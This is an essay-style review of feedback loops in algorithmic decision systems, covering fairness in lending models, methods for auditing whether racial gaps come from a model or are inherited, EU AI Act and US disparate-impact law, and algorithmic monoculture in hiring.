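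The borrowers in these lending models also make no choices. They don't save more when they could newly qualify for a loan, and they don't stop applying after a refusal. Either response could change which policy is best. In Coate and Loury's model, by contrast, workers learn a skill if they expect employers to reward it, so a fairer rule can change how many of them are qualified.

Most of these policies also require the lender to know each applicant's group. To equalise either rate in the example, the bank approves B applicants with a 70 per cent chance of repaying and refuses A applicants with the same chance. This is disparate treatment, and Liu and colleagues note that separate thresholds may face legal challenges. Jabbari and Wang's investment policy is an exception because it applies one standard to both groups.

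### Remedies for a system of institutions

Reskin considers the whole set of institutions in her proposals. She suggests intervening at leverage points, where a change in one place has large effects in others. She also suggests acting in several domains at once, and isolating a domain so that disparities elsewhere no longer affect it.

McMillon's model shows how these proposals could work. In the earlier example, wealth and neighbourhood affected each other with a strength of 0.5, and both gaps persisted. If one of the two links is weakened to 0.4, the gaps fade, eventually halving about every 13 periods. If both are weakened to 0.4, the gaps eventually halve about every seven periods. If one link is cut entirely, the other domain no longer affects the domain it fed into, whose gap then halves every period. In this loop, weakening either link by the same amount has the same long-run effect,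 so the better link to target is whichever is easier to change.

The value of Reskin's remedies depends on how strong the links between domains actually are. If the links are weak, acting in several domains at once has little advantage over treating each separately.

Like a leverage point, the investment policy uses a change now to improve what people can get later. Both may require giving up more at first than a rule that only equalises today's decisions, so anyone who judged them after one round might abandon them too early.

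But the lending models cover only one domain. Dankloff et al. point out in *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics* that research on long-term fairness mostly models how decisions change applicants' own features, such as credit scores. Employers, schools and landlords affect the starting scores, but these models leave out their later effects.

Suppose instead that discrimination at work and in housing lowers group B's average score by 20 points every round, through lost jobs and higher rents. With equal true-positive rates, B would gain 18 points from its loans, so its average score would still fall by 2 points even though the bank met the fairness rule. The investment policy would also fail for some borrowers. Someone in group B with a 70 per cent chance of repaying gains 7.5 points from a loan on average, which is less than the 20 she would lose to discrimination,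 so her score would tend to fall instead of rising towards the top.

Liu and colleagues limited their analysis to one round partly because, over longer periods, background economic conditions might outweigh the effect of the loans. *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* (2024) starts more broadly, with the gaps in wealth and home ownership that have outlasted laws against discrimination, and uses American mortgage data to simulate several kinds of policy intervention.

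A bank acting alone could try to keep discrimination elsewhere from affecting its lending by ignoring information that reflects it, such as gaps in employment. But if that discrimination has left some applicants less able to repay, the bank would lend to more people who default, and their credit scores would fall. To avoid this harm, someone would also have to change what happens to borrowers, for example by insuring their repayments against job loss.

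## How can an auditor tell a feedback loop from an inherited gap?

An auditor has to find out whether a gap comes from the bank's own model or from the labour market, because the two need different remedies. Correcting the model addresses the first and insuring borrowers against job loss addresses the second, but neither remedy does much about the other kind of gap. The bank's results over time are not enough to identify the source.

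Suppose a bank approves 80 per cent of the white applicants who would repay and 70 per cent of the Black applicants who would in the first year it uses a model. By the fourth year, the rate for Black applicants has fallen to 60 per cent while the rate for white applicants is unchanged, so the gap has doubled. The bank may have retrained the model on records with few loans to Black borrowers, which made it worse at recognising those who would repay. The bank's refusals may have left Black applicants with thinner credit files. Or a large local employer may have closed for reasons unconnected with the bank. The first two explanations are feedback loops, while in the third the model passes on a disadvantage that arose elsewhere.

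To separate these explanations, the auditor needs a comparison that the bank's ordinary records don't contain. There are four main ways to get one.

| Design | What it can show | Main cost | Who might be harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the first model, frozen, beside the retrained one | Whether retraining changed the gap in predictions | New cases with known outcomes in every period | Nobody directly, if the frozen model makes no decisions |
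| Decide a small random share of cases without the model | Whether the model is wrong about people it refuses | Losses on bad decisions | People who get a loan they can't repay |
| Use the system in some areas and not in others | Its whole effect, including its effect on people | Years of data from many areas | Residents of the areas with the worse system |
| Measure outcomes from an independent source | Whether the system's records have drifted from reality | Large surveys, or other organisations' data | People whose private data the auditor links |

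### Keeping the first model

A frozen model is a copy of the first deployed model that the bank keeps unchanged. In the fourth year, the auditor gives the same applications to the frozen model and the retrained one. If the frozen model would approve 80 per cent of good applicants in one group and 70 per cent in the other, retraining caused the growth in the gap. If it would approve 80 and 60 per cent, the applications have changed.

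Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, examine how reliable this comparison is. In each reporting period, both models score the same new cases, whose outcomes are known and which played no part in training or in any decision to update. The auditor works out each model's gap between the groups, ignores its direction, and averages the difference over all periods:

D = average of (size of updated model's gap − size of frozen model's gap)

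The auditor does this separately for true-positive rates and false-positive rates. In lending, the false-positive rate is the share of people who would not repay but are approved, out of all those who would not repay. If D is positive, updating has widened the gap on average.

An average can hide a trend. If the difference is −3, −1, +1 and +3 points in four successive periods, D is zero, although retraining is adding 2 points to the gap every period. An auditor should therefore check the difference in each period as well as D.

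Ignoring the gap's direction also introduces a bias. Suppose the frozen model approves exactly half of the good applicants in both groups. By chance, one sample might show a 2-point gap favouring the first group and the next a 2-point gap favouring the second. These average to zero if the auditor keeps the signs, but to 2 points if she ignores them. Now suppose the updated model approves 50 per cent of one group and 55 per cent of the other. Chance seldom reverses a gap of that size in a large sample, so she still estimates it at about 5 points. She therefore concludes that the gap grew by about 3 points, when it actually grew by 5.

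| People counted in each period (smaller group, larger group) | How a true rise of 5 points appears, on average |
|---|---|
| 25, 100 | 0.9 points |
| 100, 400 | 1.7 points |
| 500, 2,000 | 3.05 points |

Adding more periods of the same size doesn't remove this bias. With ten periods, the estimates vary about a third as much as with one, but they still cluster around the wrong figure, so the auditor becomes more confident in it. Larger samples within each period help, but they are hard to obtain because only people with the relevant outcome count. If one applicant in ten would default, she needs about 5,000 applicants from the smaller group in every period to measure false-positive rates among 500 people in that group.

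The verdict also depends on how the auditor calculates her margin of error. Ceross and Zhu simulated 20 histories of a model updated on a fixed schedule, and audited each history 100 times with 1,250 cases per period. They counted an audit as finding a rise or a fall only if its whole 95 per cent interval lay more than half a point from zero. They compared two standard ways of calculating this interval, using the same data for both. Both methods draw thousands of new samples from the original one and estimate D in each. The percentile method takes the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of these estimates, and the basic method flips that range around the original estimate.

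For example, if the original estimate is −2 and the percentile interval runs from −3.2 to +0.4, the basic interval runs from −4.4 to −0.8. Both are 3.6 points wide, but the percentile interval is inconclusive because it includes zero, while an auditor using the basic interval would conclude that updating reduced the gap.

| Result of 2,000 audits of true-positive rates | Percentile method | Basic method |
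|---|---|---|
| Intervals that contained the true change | 92.2% | 84.6% |
| Correct verdicts | 78 | 376 |
| Wrong verdicts | 3 | 43 |
| No verdict | 1,919 | 1,581 |

With the basic method, the auditor reached nearly five times as many correct verdicts as with the percentile method, but the share of her verdicts that were wrong rose from about 4 to 10 per cent. In 13 of the 43 wrong verdicts, she reported a reduction that hadn't happened, which could persuade a company to stop looking. In some of the other simulations, the basic intervals contained the true change more often, so the percentile method isn't always better. But if a company chose between the methods after seeing the results, it could often pick the verdict it wanted.

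The percentile method left 96 per cent of these audits without a verdict. In another test, where the true rise was 5 points, the most cautious method Ceross and Zhu tried reached no verdict in any of 2,000 audits. An inconclusive audit is therefore weak evidence that updating did no harm.

They also compared updated and frozen models on US census records about employment in 29 states. Updating narrowed the gap in false-positive rates between Black and white people by 0.7 points when every record counted equally, but widened it by 0.5 points when each record counted for the number of people it represented. The false-positive rate for Black people rose in both cases, which the gap alone would not show.

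Even a perfectly accurate comparison of the two models can miss a feedback loop, because both models score the same applicants, and the bank's earlier decisions have already affected those applicants. If three years of refusals have thinned Black applicants' credit files, the frozen model may approve only 60 per cent of good Black applicants, just as the retrained model does. D is then zero, although the bank's decisions have doubled the frozen model's gap from 10 to 20 points. Since that model never changed, the auditor knows that the applicants or their files did, but not whether the bank or the closed factory is responsible.

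### Deciding some cases at random

Both models need cases with known outcomes, and the bank has none for the people it refused. The bank can get some by approving a small random share of the applicants its model would refuse.

Suppose the model predicts that 60 per cent of these applicants will repay. If 80 per cent do, the model underestimates their repayment rate, perhaps because it had too few records. If 60 per cent do, the prediction is right and the gap in approvals reflects a real difference in repayment. But the bank could have caused part of that difference if its refusals made people less able to repay later.

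Suppose the bank makes 100 such loans, earning 1 unit on each one repaid and losing 4 on each default. If the true repayment rate is 60 per cent, it expects to lose 100 units. The measured rate has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and halving that margin takes 400 loans and an expected loss of 400 units. If 80 per cent repay, the bank breaks even, so the test loses money mainly when the model was right.

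Borrowers can lose as well. By Liu and colleagues' figures, the average credit score of a group in which 60 per cent repay would fall by 15 points. The audit would therefore harm some of the people it is meant to protect. The bank could limit this harm by making the test loans small or agreeing not to report defaults on them. It could also leave out the applicants most likely to default, but then it would not learn whether the model's refusals of those applicants are correct.

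A police department could send a few patrols to randomly chosen streets, though this would mean more policing in places that may not need it. It would be unacceptable to release defendants or leave children in dangerous homes at random, but researchers can sometimes study cases that were assigned to strict or lenient officials by chance, as they did with child abuse reports in Michigan.

### Estimating the outcomes nobody recorded

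The bank needs fewer random approvals if it estimates the missing outcomes. In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi and colleagues train a second model to predict whether each refused applicant would have repaid. They then calculate the gap between the groups from the real outcomes of accepted applicants and the predicted outcomes of refused ones.

The predictions can distort the result. For the gap between the shares of groups A and B that would repay,

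estimated gap = true gap + (A's refusal rate × A's error) − (B's refusal rate × B's error)

where a group's error is the average amount by which the predictions overstate repayment among its refused applicants. Suppose 90 per cent of A and 80 per cent of B would repay, so the true gap is 10 points. The bank refuses 60 per cent of B, and its predictions are right for A but 15 points too high for B. The estimated gap is then 10 − 0.6 × 15 = 1 point. A bank under orders to reduce the estimated gap could do so by refusing more of group B and being too optimistic about the people it turned away.

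Valdrighi and colleagues therefore limit both the estimated gap and the possible distortion from the predictions. To keep the true gap below 5 points, each must be below 2.5. They use accepted applicants who resemble the refused ones to estimate the distortion. If a type of applicant makes up 40 per cent of those refused but only 5 per cent of those accepted, each accepted applicant of that type counts eight times. The bank has no such data for a type it has never accepted, so their algorithm penalises a policy more heavily the less its accepted applicants resemble its refused ones. This pushes the bank to keep approving some people it is unsure about.

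They tested the method on simulated populations whose starting characteristics came from real data. The table shows the true gap in percentage points, using a different measure in each setting: true-positive rates for lending, the share of correct decisions for bail, and the share of students able to pass an exam for school admissions.

| Method | Lending | Bail | School admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
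| Maximise reward only | 38 | 9 | 15 |
| Fairness methods that use accepted people's outcomes | 30 to 41 | 6 to 13 | 14 to 18 |
| New method | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| Fairness method given everyone's outcomes | 5 | 8 | 12 |

In lending, the ordinary fairness methods did about as badly as no fairness method, because the true-positive rate among accepted people is always 100 per cent. The new method closed most of the gap, but the lender made less money. Its funds grew from 1,000 units to about 1,250, compared with 1,625 when it maximised profit.

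In school admissions, even the method that received everyone's outcomes left a 12-point gap, because students' chances of passing depended mostly on where they started. This gap was inherited, and the admissions policy could do little about it in these simulations. As in the lending models, the researchers relied on assumptions about how people respond to decisions.

### Comparing whole areas

To measure how a system affects people, an auditor has to compare people who have lived under it with people who haven't. She could randomly assign some areas to the retrained model, some to the frozen model and some to ordinary human decisions, and follow them all for years. The difference between the retrained and frozen areas would show the whole effect of retraining, including any effect on credit files, applications or crime. This works only if each area keeps its own records and trains its own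 model, which was not the case in the Los Angeles policing trial.

The main difficulty is getting enough areas. Suppose the auditor assigns ten areas to each model, and the growth of the racial gap varies between areas by about 6 points for unrelated reasons, such as factory closures. Her margin of error will be between 5 and 6 points, so she could easily miss a loop that added 3 points. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take more than 30 areas for each model. People also cross boundaries, for example when an applicant refused in one town applies in the next, which makes the areas look more alike than they otherwise would.

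An auditor who already suspects that retraining harms Black residents would struggle to justify continuing it for years in randomly chosen towns. A city could instead introduce the system one area at a time, in random order. That would share the burden more evenly, but the comparison would end once every area had the system.

### Evidence from outside the system

If recorded crime rises in a heavily patrolled district, the auditor can survey residents on whether they have been victims more often. An increase that appears only in police records suggests that the patrols produced it. Lum and Isaac's health survey and Blattner and Nelson's records of other loans are evidence of this kind.

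An auditor needs a very large survey to detect a small difference in crime rates. If 10 per cent of residents in one district and 11 per cent in another have been victims of crime, the auditor must interview about 7,200 people in each district to estimate the difference to within a percentage point. In the urn model, a difference of that size eventually sent every patrol to one district.

The source must also be independent of the system. Calls to the police aren't fully independent, since Jabri found that reports of gunshots rose where police patrolled. Surveys miss people who refuse to answer, who may have the most reason to distrust officials. Linking survey answers or bank records to named individuals also puts their privacy at risk.

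### Watching without raising false alarms

Any of these designs may run for years, and an auditor who sees signs of harm should be able to act before the study ends. But repeated testing makes a false alarm more likely. If she tests a fair system every month on new data, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm over a year is 46 per cent.

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, avoid this by treating the audit as a gamble. An imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the system favours one group. Before each round she chooses a stake s between −0.5 and 0.5. The system then decides one case from each group, and her money changes as follows:

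new amount = old amount × (1 + s × (decision for A − decision for B))

An approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0. With a stake of 0.4, the auditor gains 40 per cent if the system approves the applicant from A and refuses the one from B, and loses 40 per cent in the opposite case. If both groups have the same approval rate, she cannot make money on average however she chooses her stakes, and the chance that she ever reaches 20 units is at most 5 per cent. She can therefore check after every decision, for as long as she likes, and raise the alarm at 20 units with at most that chance of a false alarm.

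Large gaps take fewer decisions to detect. If the system approves 70 per cent of group A and 50 per cent of group B, an auditor who already knew the best stake to bet would need about 73 pairs of decisions on average to detect the gap. If the rates are 70 and 65 per cent, she would need about 1,050. In practice she needs more, because she has to learn the best stake as she goes.

The method still works if the bank retrains its model or the applicants change. It can also use cases that the auditor didn't sample evenly, if she knows each case's chance of being chosen. In a test on census data, Chugg and colleagues replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 rounds. The betting method kept false alarms within the limit, while an ordinary test, even with a correction for repeated use, sometimes exceeded its limit. The betting method may miss a gap that opens briefly and closes again.

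An alarm shows that a gap exists, but an inherited gap would set it off as readily as a feedback loop would. The auditor could in principle look for a loop by betting on something else, such as whether replacing the frozen model with the retrained one raises approvals more for A than for B. That test would have the same blind spot as any comparison of two models on the same people.

In *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties*, Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2023) propose a monitor for populations that change in response to the decisions being monitored. It estimates the current gap between two groups' average credit scores. Scores seen at different times aren't directly comparable, so the monitor needs a rule for how each decision shifts the average. If a repaid loan adds one point to a borrower's score and the group has 1,000 members, the group's average rises by 0.001. If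 loans have raised the group's average by 3 points since last month, the monitor counts an applicant's score of 600 from last month as 603.

This gives an up-to-date figure, but by using the rule, the auditor assumes what the audit is meant to find out. If layoffs have meanwhile lowered the group's scores by 20 points, a rule that covers only loans will give the wrong gap. Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated lending and on a simulated search for incidents. The rule was known in both simulations.

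*Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), a survey of monitoring methods, distinguishes the latest gap from the average gap over the whole sequence. If the gap is 0 points in the first three measurements and 12 in the fourth, the average is only 3. The latest gap is a better warning of a growing loop, although it is based on less data.

Outsiders often have less access than these methods require. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) considers an auditor who can only send cases to a deployed system and see its answers. She draws the cases from a fixed pool, so she can find unfairness in the system's answers but can't see how its decisions have affected the population.

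### Race data and changing categories

An auditor can't make any of these comparisons without knowing people's race, which a bank or employer may never have recorded. Errors in recorded race can also distort the measured gap. If 10 per cent of the people in each of two equally large groups are recorded as members of the other, a true gap of 10 points looks like 8. If record-keeping then improves, the gap seems to grow even though no decision has changed.

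New categories can have a similar effect. Suppose a bank approves 50 of 100 Black applicants. It then adds a "multiracial" category, and 20 of these applicants choose it, including 16 who were approved. The approval rate among the remaining 80 is 42.5 per cent, so the gap with white applicants widens by 7.5 points. To avoid mistaking this for a feedback loop, the bank should record both the old and new categories for a few years.

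In Europe, data on racial or ethnic origin have special legal protection. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the EU AI Act in July 2026, allows developers and users of AI systems to process such data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. The regulation gives cases where outputs influence later inputs as a particular reason to process the data, both for systems outside the high-risk category and for organisations that use high-risk systems without developing them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) points out that the regulation permits this processing but doesn't oblige anyone to look for bias.

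Organisations must delete the data once they have corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends. Deman (2026), in a thesis on the Act, argues that it is hard to tell when bias has been corrected because monitoring for it never really ends. A feedback loop makes this especially hard because a disparity can return after a correction. Without the old data, an auditor could not compare the periods before and after the correction.

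### What the law requires companies to watch

Article 15(4) of the AI Act explicitly addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that "continue to learn after being placed on the market". Developers must eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must take measures against any loops that remain. The high-risk category includes many systems used in hiring, lending, public benefits, policing and migration. But the police uses it lists concern individual people, so software that ranks places, as PredPol did, may not be covered.

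Deman criticises the phrase "as far as possible" as vague and notes that no case law yet clarifies the requirements. The words "continue to learn" also seem to exclude systems like the British visa tool and loops that don't need retraining, such as the one through thin credit files. Article 10 is broader because it requires developers to examine their training data for bias, especially where outputs influence future inputs, but it too covers data rather than what happens to people.

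Article 72 requires developers to collect and analyse data on how a high-risk system performs after it is sold. Ceross and Zhu suggest that their comparison of updated and frozen models could contribute to this monitoring. But the Act's preamble, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, excludes sensitive operational data held by police from it. If that exclusion covers patrol logs, the developer of a policing system would lack the data it most needs to find a loop.

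The July 2026 regulation also postponed many of these duties.

| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Articles 10 and 15, for uses such as hiring, credit and migration | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 10 and 15, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Official guidance on monitoring plans under Article 72 | Due by 2 September 2027 |
| Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

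The regulation's explanation of the delay doesn't mention Article 72, which suggests that the article still formally applies from 2 August 2026. But the delay covers the rules that define a high-risk system, so Article 72 has little to apply to before December 2027.

A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt from the rules unless its design later changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by 2030. The regulation's explanation of this exemption doesn't specify whether retraining counts as a design change. A bank that deploys a model in 2027 and retrains it every year could argue that the design hasn't changed.

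Public bodies that enforce the right to non-discrimination can ask the market regulator for any documents kept under the Act, and the regulator must obtain them from the company if necessary. An equality body might get audit results this way without going to court. But it can't get a comparison with a frozen model if the company never kept one. Deman also argues that the Act regulates bias as a technical property and leaves discrimination to other laws, so a system that complies with the Act could still discriminate.

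In the United States, the closest equivalent is disparate-impact law, which lets people challenge a neutral practice for its effects. An executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give such cases low priority. Workers can still sue under the 1991 statute that wrote disparate impact into employment law, because an executive order cannot repeal a statute. In December 2025, the Justice Department withdrew its own rules against disparate impact in programmes that it funds, which include many police departments. Private citizens had been unable to sue to enforce such rules since a Supreme Court decision in 2001, and the withdrawal means that the government can no longer use them to challenge a policing algorithm for its effects.

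A worker who sues must usually identify the particular practice that causes the disparity, which fits the National Research Council's remark that the law treats discrimination as an event. But she doesn't have to show where the disparity began. In *Griggs*, the company had to justify its diploma requirement even though the disparity had begun partly in the schools. A court could therefore rule against a hiring model without deciding whether its gap was inherited or came from a feedback loop, although the employer would need to know the source of the gap to correct it.

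## Do learned systems lack the history that institutions have?

An employer that finds a fault in its hiring model can delete the model and train another within days. Nobody can replace a police department or a housing market that quickly, which is one reason to doubt that learned systems and institutions sustain disparities in the same way.

An institution's members learn its habits from older colleagues and teach them to newer ones. It also has unwritten norms, and some members may gain from keeping things as they are. A model has no members, norms or interests. It turns inputs into scores, and the only past it keeps is its training data and the numbers fitted to them. Its owner can copy it, restore an earlier version, or run it again on the same people. If structural racism works through history, norms and interests, then a formula that keeps sending patrols to the same street merely has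 a fault that an engineer can repair.

The best support for this argument comes from a sociology paper, *Rethinking Racism* (Bonilla-Silva, 1997), which describes societies that partly organise economic, political and social life by placing people in racial categories. The group at the top tends to get better pay, more political power and higher esteem. Because the groups receive different rewards, they develop different interests, which show in their struggles to keep or change the arrangement. In 1922, for example, striking white workers in South Africa called on the workers of the world to unite "for a White South Africa". One of the government's concessions was a law that kept Black workers out of apprenticeships.

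Interests help explain why such a society survives reform, because the people who gained from one practice look for another when it ends. Bonilla-Silva points out that the struggle against slavery mostly led to new racial arrangements, because the rest of the population had enough power to keep some of its privileges. A patrol formula has no interests to protect, so if a police department filters the formula's input data, the formula does not try to favour the same district in another way.

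But Bonilla-Silva also criticises scholars who treat racism today as a remnant of slavery, and he explains its persistence by how society works now. If he is right, a model's lack of interests, rather than its lack of a long past, sets it apart from an institution.

### Where a model gets its past

People choose a model's records, labels and purpose. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied pymetrics, a company whose software screened job applicants for 156 employers. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. To build a model for a job, pymetrics uses the game results of at least 50 people who already do that job for the employer as examples of success, and contrasts them with random profiles from its database. The employer influences the model mainly by choosing which employees serve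 as examples.

Even a new model of this kind takes its standard for a good applicant from the people the employer hired and kept in earlier years. If the employer used to recruit through its workers' acquaintances, 50 of those recruits may now set the standard for everyone else. This history need not affect the model's recommendations, since pymetrics tries to remove racial gaps from each model and the games contain no overt demographic information. Bommasani and colleagues still found racial gaps in the recommendations for many jobs. They could not trace the gaps to the choice of employees because they could not see how pymetrics had developed each model.

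A model's purpose also comes from the institution that uses it. Ben Green, a data scientist at the University of Michigan, worked on an algorithm to help prevent gun violence. In *Ben Green on Algorithmic Realism* (2026), he recalls that police departments across the United States were using similar systems to arrest people at risk instead of supporting them. The same prediction can lead to a visit from a social worker or from the police, and a police visit is more likely to add arrests to the records.

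If developers remove an input that stands in for race and helps to predict the label, retraining puts more weight on other inputs that carry the same information. Training can therefore imitate one effect of group interest, in which people who gain from a banned practice find a substitute. The model gains nothing, but its developers trained it to predict that label accurately, so any interest in the result belongs to the organisation that chose the label.

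The argument that learned systems lack the history institutions have is therefore sound for a model on its own, but much weaker for a decision system, which includes the organisation that uses the model.

### Three swaps

To find out which part of a decision system carries a disparity, we can imagine replacing one part and keeping the rest.

A police department might get a new model but keep its old records. Ensign and colleagues simulated something close to this with PredPol's model and data from Oakland, refitting the model every day to the previous 180 days of recorded incidents. They ran the simulation 300 times, each covering a year. When only discovered crimes counted, the split of patrols between two areas varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the correct split.

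The historical data contained 609 incidents for one area and 7 for another, although dividing patrols between them by estimated drug use would have given the first only 61 per cent. In the second half of the year, the model no longer learned from any of the original records. But each new record came from a patrol sent on the basis of earlier records, so discarding the original records was not enough to remove their influence.

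A new model can reduce a disparity without new records if its developers give it a different objective. The two hiring models that Li and colleagues tested started from the same interviews, but the one with a bonus for uncertainty chose almost six times as large a share of Black and Hispanic applicants. The hospital algorithm that used spending as a sign of need would have chosen more Black patients if its developers had trained it to predict illness instead.

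Ensign and colleagues kept the PredPol model but changed its records, discarding more of the crimes found in the area it favoured. The forecasts were still noisy, but they then fluctuated around the correct split. Another year of ordinary patrol records would not have had this effect, because the forecasts would have influenced those records too.

The department or employer also has to refit the model to the new records. If an employer deleted the files of the 50 employees used to train a pymetrics model, the model would still score applicants by the standard it had learned from them.

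Finally, the effect of replacing an organisation's staff but keeping its rules depends on the kind of institution. *Against ‘institutional racism’* (Matthew, 2022) describes several. In one, the rules are neutral but some employees discriminate, so fair-minded replacements would end that discrimination. In another, the employees already apply neutral rules fairly, but the rules disadvantage a group that is already worse off for historical reasons. Replacing these employees would change nothing, and neither would replacing an official who impartially applies an openly discriminatory rule.

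A racial gap can persist after fair-minded staff replace the people who caused it. In the earlier model, suppose that each period people inherit half of the existing gap, neutral rules add back 30 per cent of it, and discrimination adds 20 units. The gap settles at 100. Once the discrimination ends, it falls to 80, 64 and then 51 over the next three periods. Without the neutral rules, it would have settled at 40 and then fallen to 20, 10 and 5. This is only a calculation, since an institution rarely replaces all its staff without changing anything else.

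In the urn model, new staff would make no difference, because the officer already records every crime honestly and patrols where the draw sends him.

The table shows what each swap would do to disparities with different causes.

| Cause of the disparity | New model, old records | Refitted model, independent records | New staff, old rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past decisions distorted the records | Usually remains | Ends | Remains |
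| Current decisions determine what enters the records | Usually remains | Ends if independent records keep arriving | Remains |
| The label measures the wrong thing | Ends if the old records contain a better label | Ends if the new records contain a better label | Remains |
| Officials treat the groups differently now | Remains | Remains in what the officials do | Ends, though its effects fade slowly |
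| Disadvantage elsewhere has made the groups differ | Remains | Remains | Remains |

An organisation could also delete all its records and start again. In the urn model, the effect depends on whether the starting counts influence the long-run split. They do when two districts have equal crime and police count only the crimes they discover, so old records of 600 to 400 keep patrols near that split. Resetting the urn to one record for each district would only replace this inherited disparity with a random one. Starting with 500 invented records for each district would work better, because it would keep the long-run split between about 47:53 and 53:47 in 95 cases out of 100.

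If one district has even slightly more crime, all patrols eventually go there, whatever the initial counts are. This disparity comes from the rule that sends patrols where crime has been discovered, not from past records, so resetting the records can't prevent it. A learned system can therefore have a disparity that depends on its history or one that its present rules would produce from any starting point. Bonilla-Silva's dispute with scholars who see racism as a legacy of slavery is about the same distinction.

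### Speed, repair and experiment

Software can respond to its own decisions much faster than a society can. PredPol's model can use today's arrests in tomorrow's forecast, while a family's wealth may take a generation to affect where its children start. A software loop can therefore do harm sooner, but an auditor may also be able to detect it within months. Some software loops are slow, though. When crime rates differ only slightly, the urn model takes millions of patrols to shift far.

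In one respect, a hiring system can preserve an applicant's history more rigidly than the employers who use it would. Pymetrics stores each applicant's game results and reuses them for any application she makes in the next 330 days, during which she can't retake the tests. If she plays badly one afternoon, those results count in her applications to every employer that uses the software during that period. Without a shared system, an interviewer at a second company would not know how she had done at the first.

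A model's owner can restore last year's version in minutes but can't undo the effects of the newer version's decisions on applicants. Bommasani and colleagues cite research that long unemployment uses up people's savings, damages their health and makes later interviews less likely. A replacement model may therefore give someone a lower score because a faulty model kept them out of work, so the feedback loop can continue after the reset.

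Researchers can experiment on models far more easily than on institutions. They can score the same applicants with hundreds of models, but they could not make a thousand people apply for hundreds of jobs at once with the same record each time. Bommasani and colleagues asked pymetrics to score 1,000 randomly chosen applicants with 495 of its models, and obtained results for 939 applicants, each of whom passed at least 52 models.

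This kind of experiment shows what the software would recommend, but not whom the employers would hire or what would happen to the people they refused. It also needs the owner's permission, so a model that is easy to test may still go untested. Bommasani and colleagues had access to the data under an agreement that lasted until the end of 2025, and they fear that their findings may discourage other companies from sharing data.

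### When many employers use the same software

In Reskin's theory, disparities in different domains affect one another, and together they shape what people believe about race. A model at a single firm does neither directly. But many firms buy their models from the same few vendors, a situation researchers call algorithmic monoculture. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, describe a common concern that if every employer or lender uses the same algorithm, an applicant with a low score may be rejected across the whole market. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), by some of the researchers who later studied pymetrics, adds the concern that shared systems will reinforce social hierarchy.

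Researchers can examine these concerns with the pymetrics data, which cover 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people between December 2018 and December 2022. The software recommended 58.3 per cent of white applicants and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants. American regulators treat a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is below four fifths of the highest group's rate and the difference is too large to be chance. With all jobs combined, the Black rate was 90 per cent of the white rate, which passes this test.

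The result changed when Bommasani and colleagues tested each job separately. About 11 per cent of the jobs with enough data failed the test for Black applicants, and these jobs received 26 per cent of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5 and 15 per cent. Combining all the jobs hid these gaps. In the same way, a hospital could hire men and women at equal rates overall while hiring only men as doctors and only women as nurses. Only about 40 per cent of applicants stated their race. The gaps are good evidence of unequal effects, but the researchers had no independent measure of how well anyone would do the job, so the gaps don't show whether the employers could justify them.

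Evidence that the same people are rejected repeatedly is harder to interpret. Among people who applied for four jobs, the software rejected 10 per cent for all four. If each job had rejected the average share of applicants, 41.8 per cent, and the decisions had been independent, about 3 per cent would have been rejected for all four. Among people who applied for ten jobs, the software rejected 4 per cent for all ten, also more than chance would predict.

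Bommasani and colleagues compared this pattern with an experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent fictitious applications to large employers and found that repeated rejections were no more common than chance would predict. But those applicants were designed to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ, so separate employers would often reject the same weak candidate even without shared software. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that their lack of data on applicants' quality affects this finding. Some of the repeated rejection probably comes from the shared system, because different models reuse the same game results, but their study can't show how much.

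Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that shared algorithms need not leave more people without work. Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates using the same ranking. The first firm hires the top candidate, and the second hires the runner-up, whom the first rejected. One person is left out, as would happen if the firms used different rankings. If the rankings are random, each candidate has a one in three chance of being that person in either case. When the number of jobs is fixed, sharing an algorithm can change who is left out but not how many people are.

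For racial inequality, however, it matters who is left out. Hedden and Raghavan show that monoculture can raise or lower the risk of excluding a whole group, depending on how biased the available algorithms are. If every algorithm ranks some group or other at the very bottom, a shared algorithm will certainly exclude one group, while different algorithms may leave every group with some jobs. If no algorithm is that biased, a shared one can't exclude a whole group, but different algorithms still could through an unlucky combination of rankings.

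The effect of smaller biases depends on whether employers make the same mistakes. Suppose ten employers use separate models, and each model is equally likely to overrate or underrate a group by 10 points. Some of these errors cancel out, so the average error is typically about 3 points. If all ten employers share one of these models, the average error is 10 points. But if the separate models have all learned from similar discrimination and underrate the group by 10 points, sharing a model makes no difference. Monoculture therefore adds least to a racial gap where discrimination is already widespread and consistent.

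Hedden and Raghavan point out that a shared model could also make discrimination easier to find and remove, because the outcomes depend on one ranking. They concede that it may learn less about unfamiliar kinds of candidate, the problem an exploration bonus is meant to solve. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) analyses a model of hiring in which monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. But one group could still suffer a large loss when the overall loss is small.

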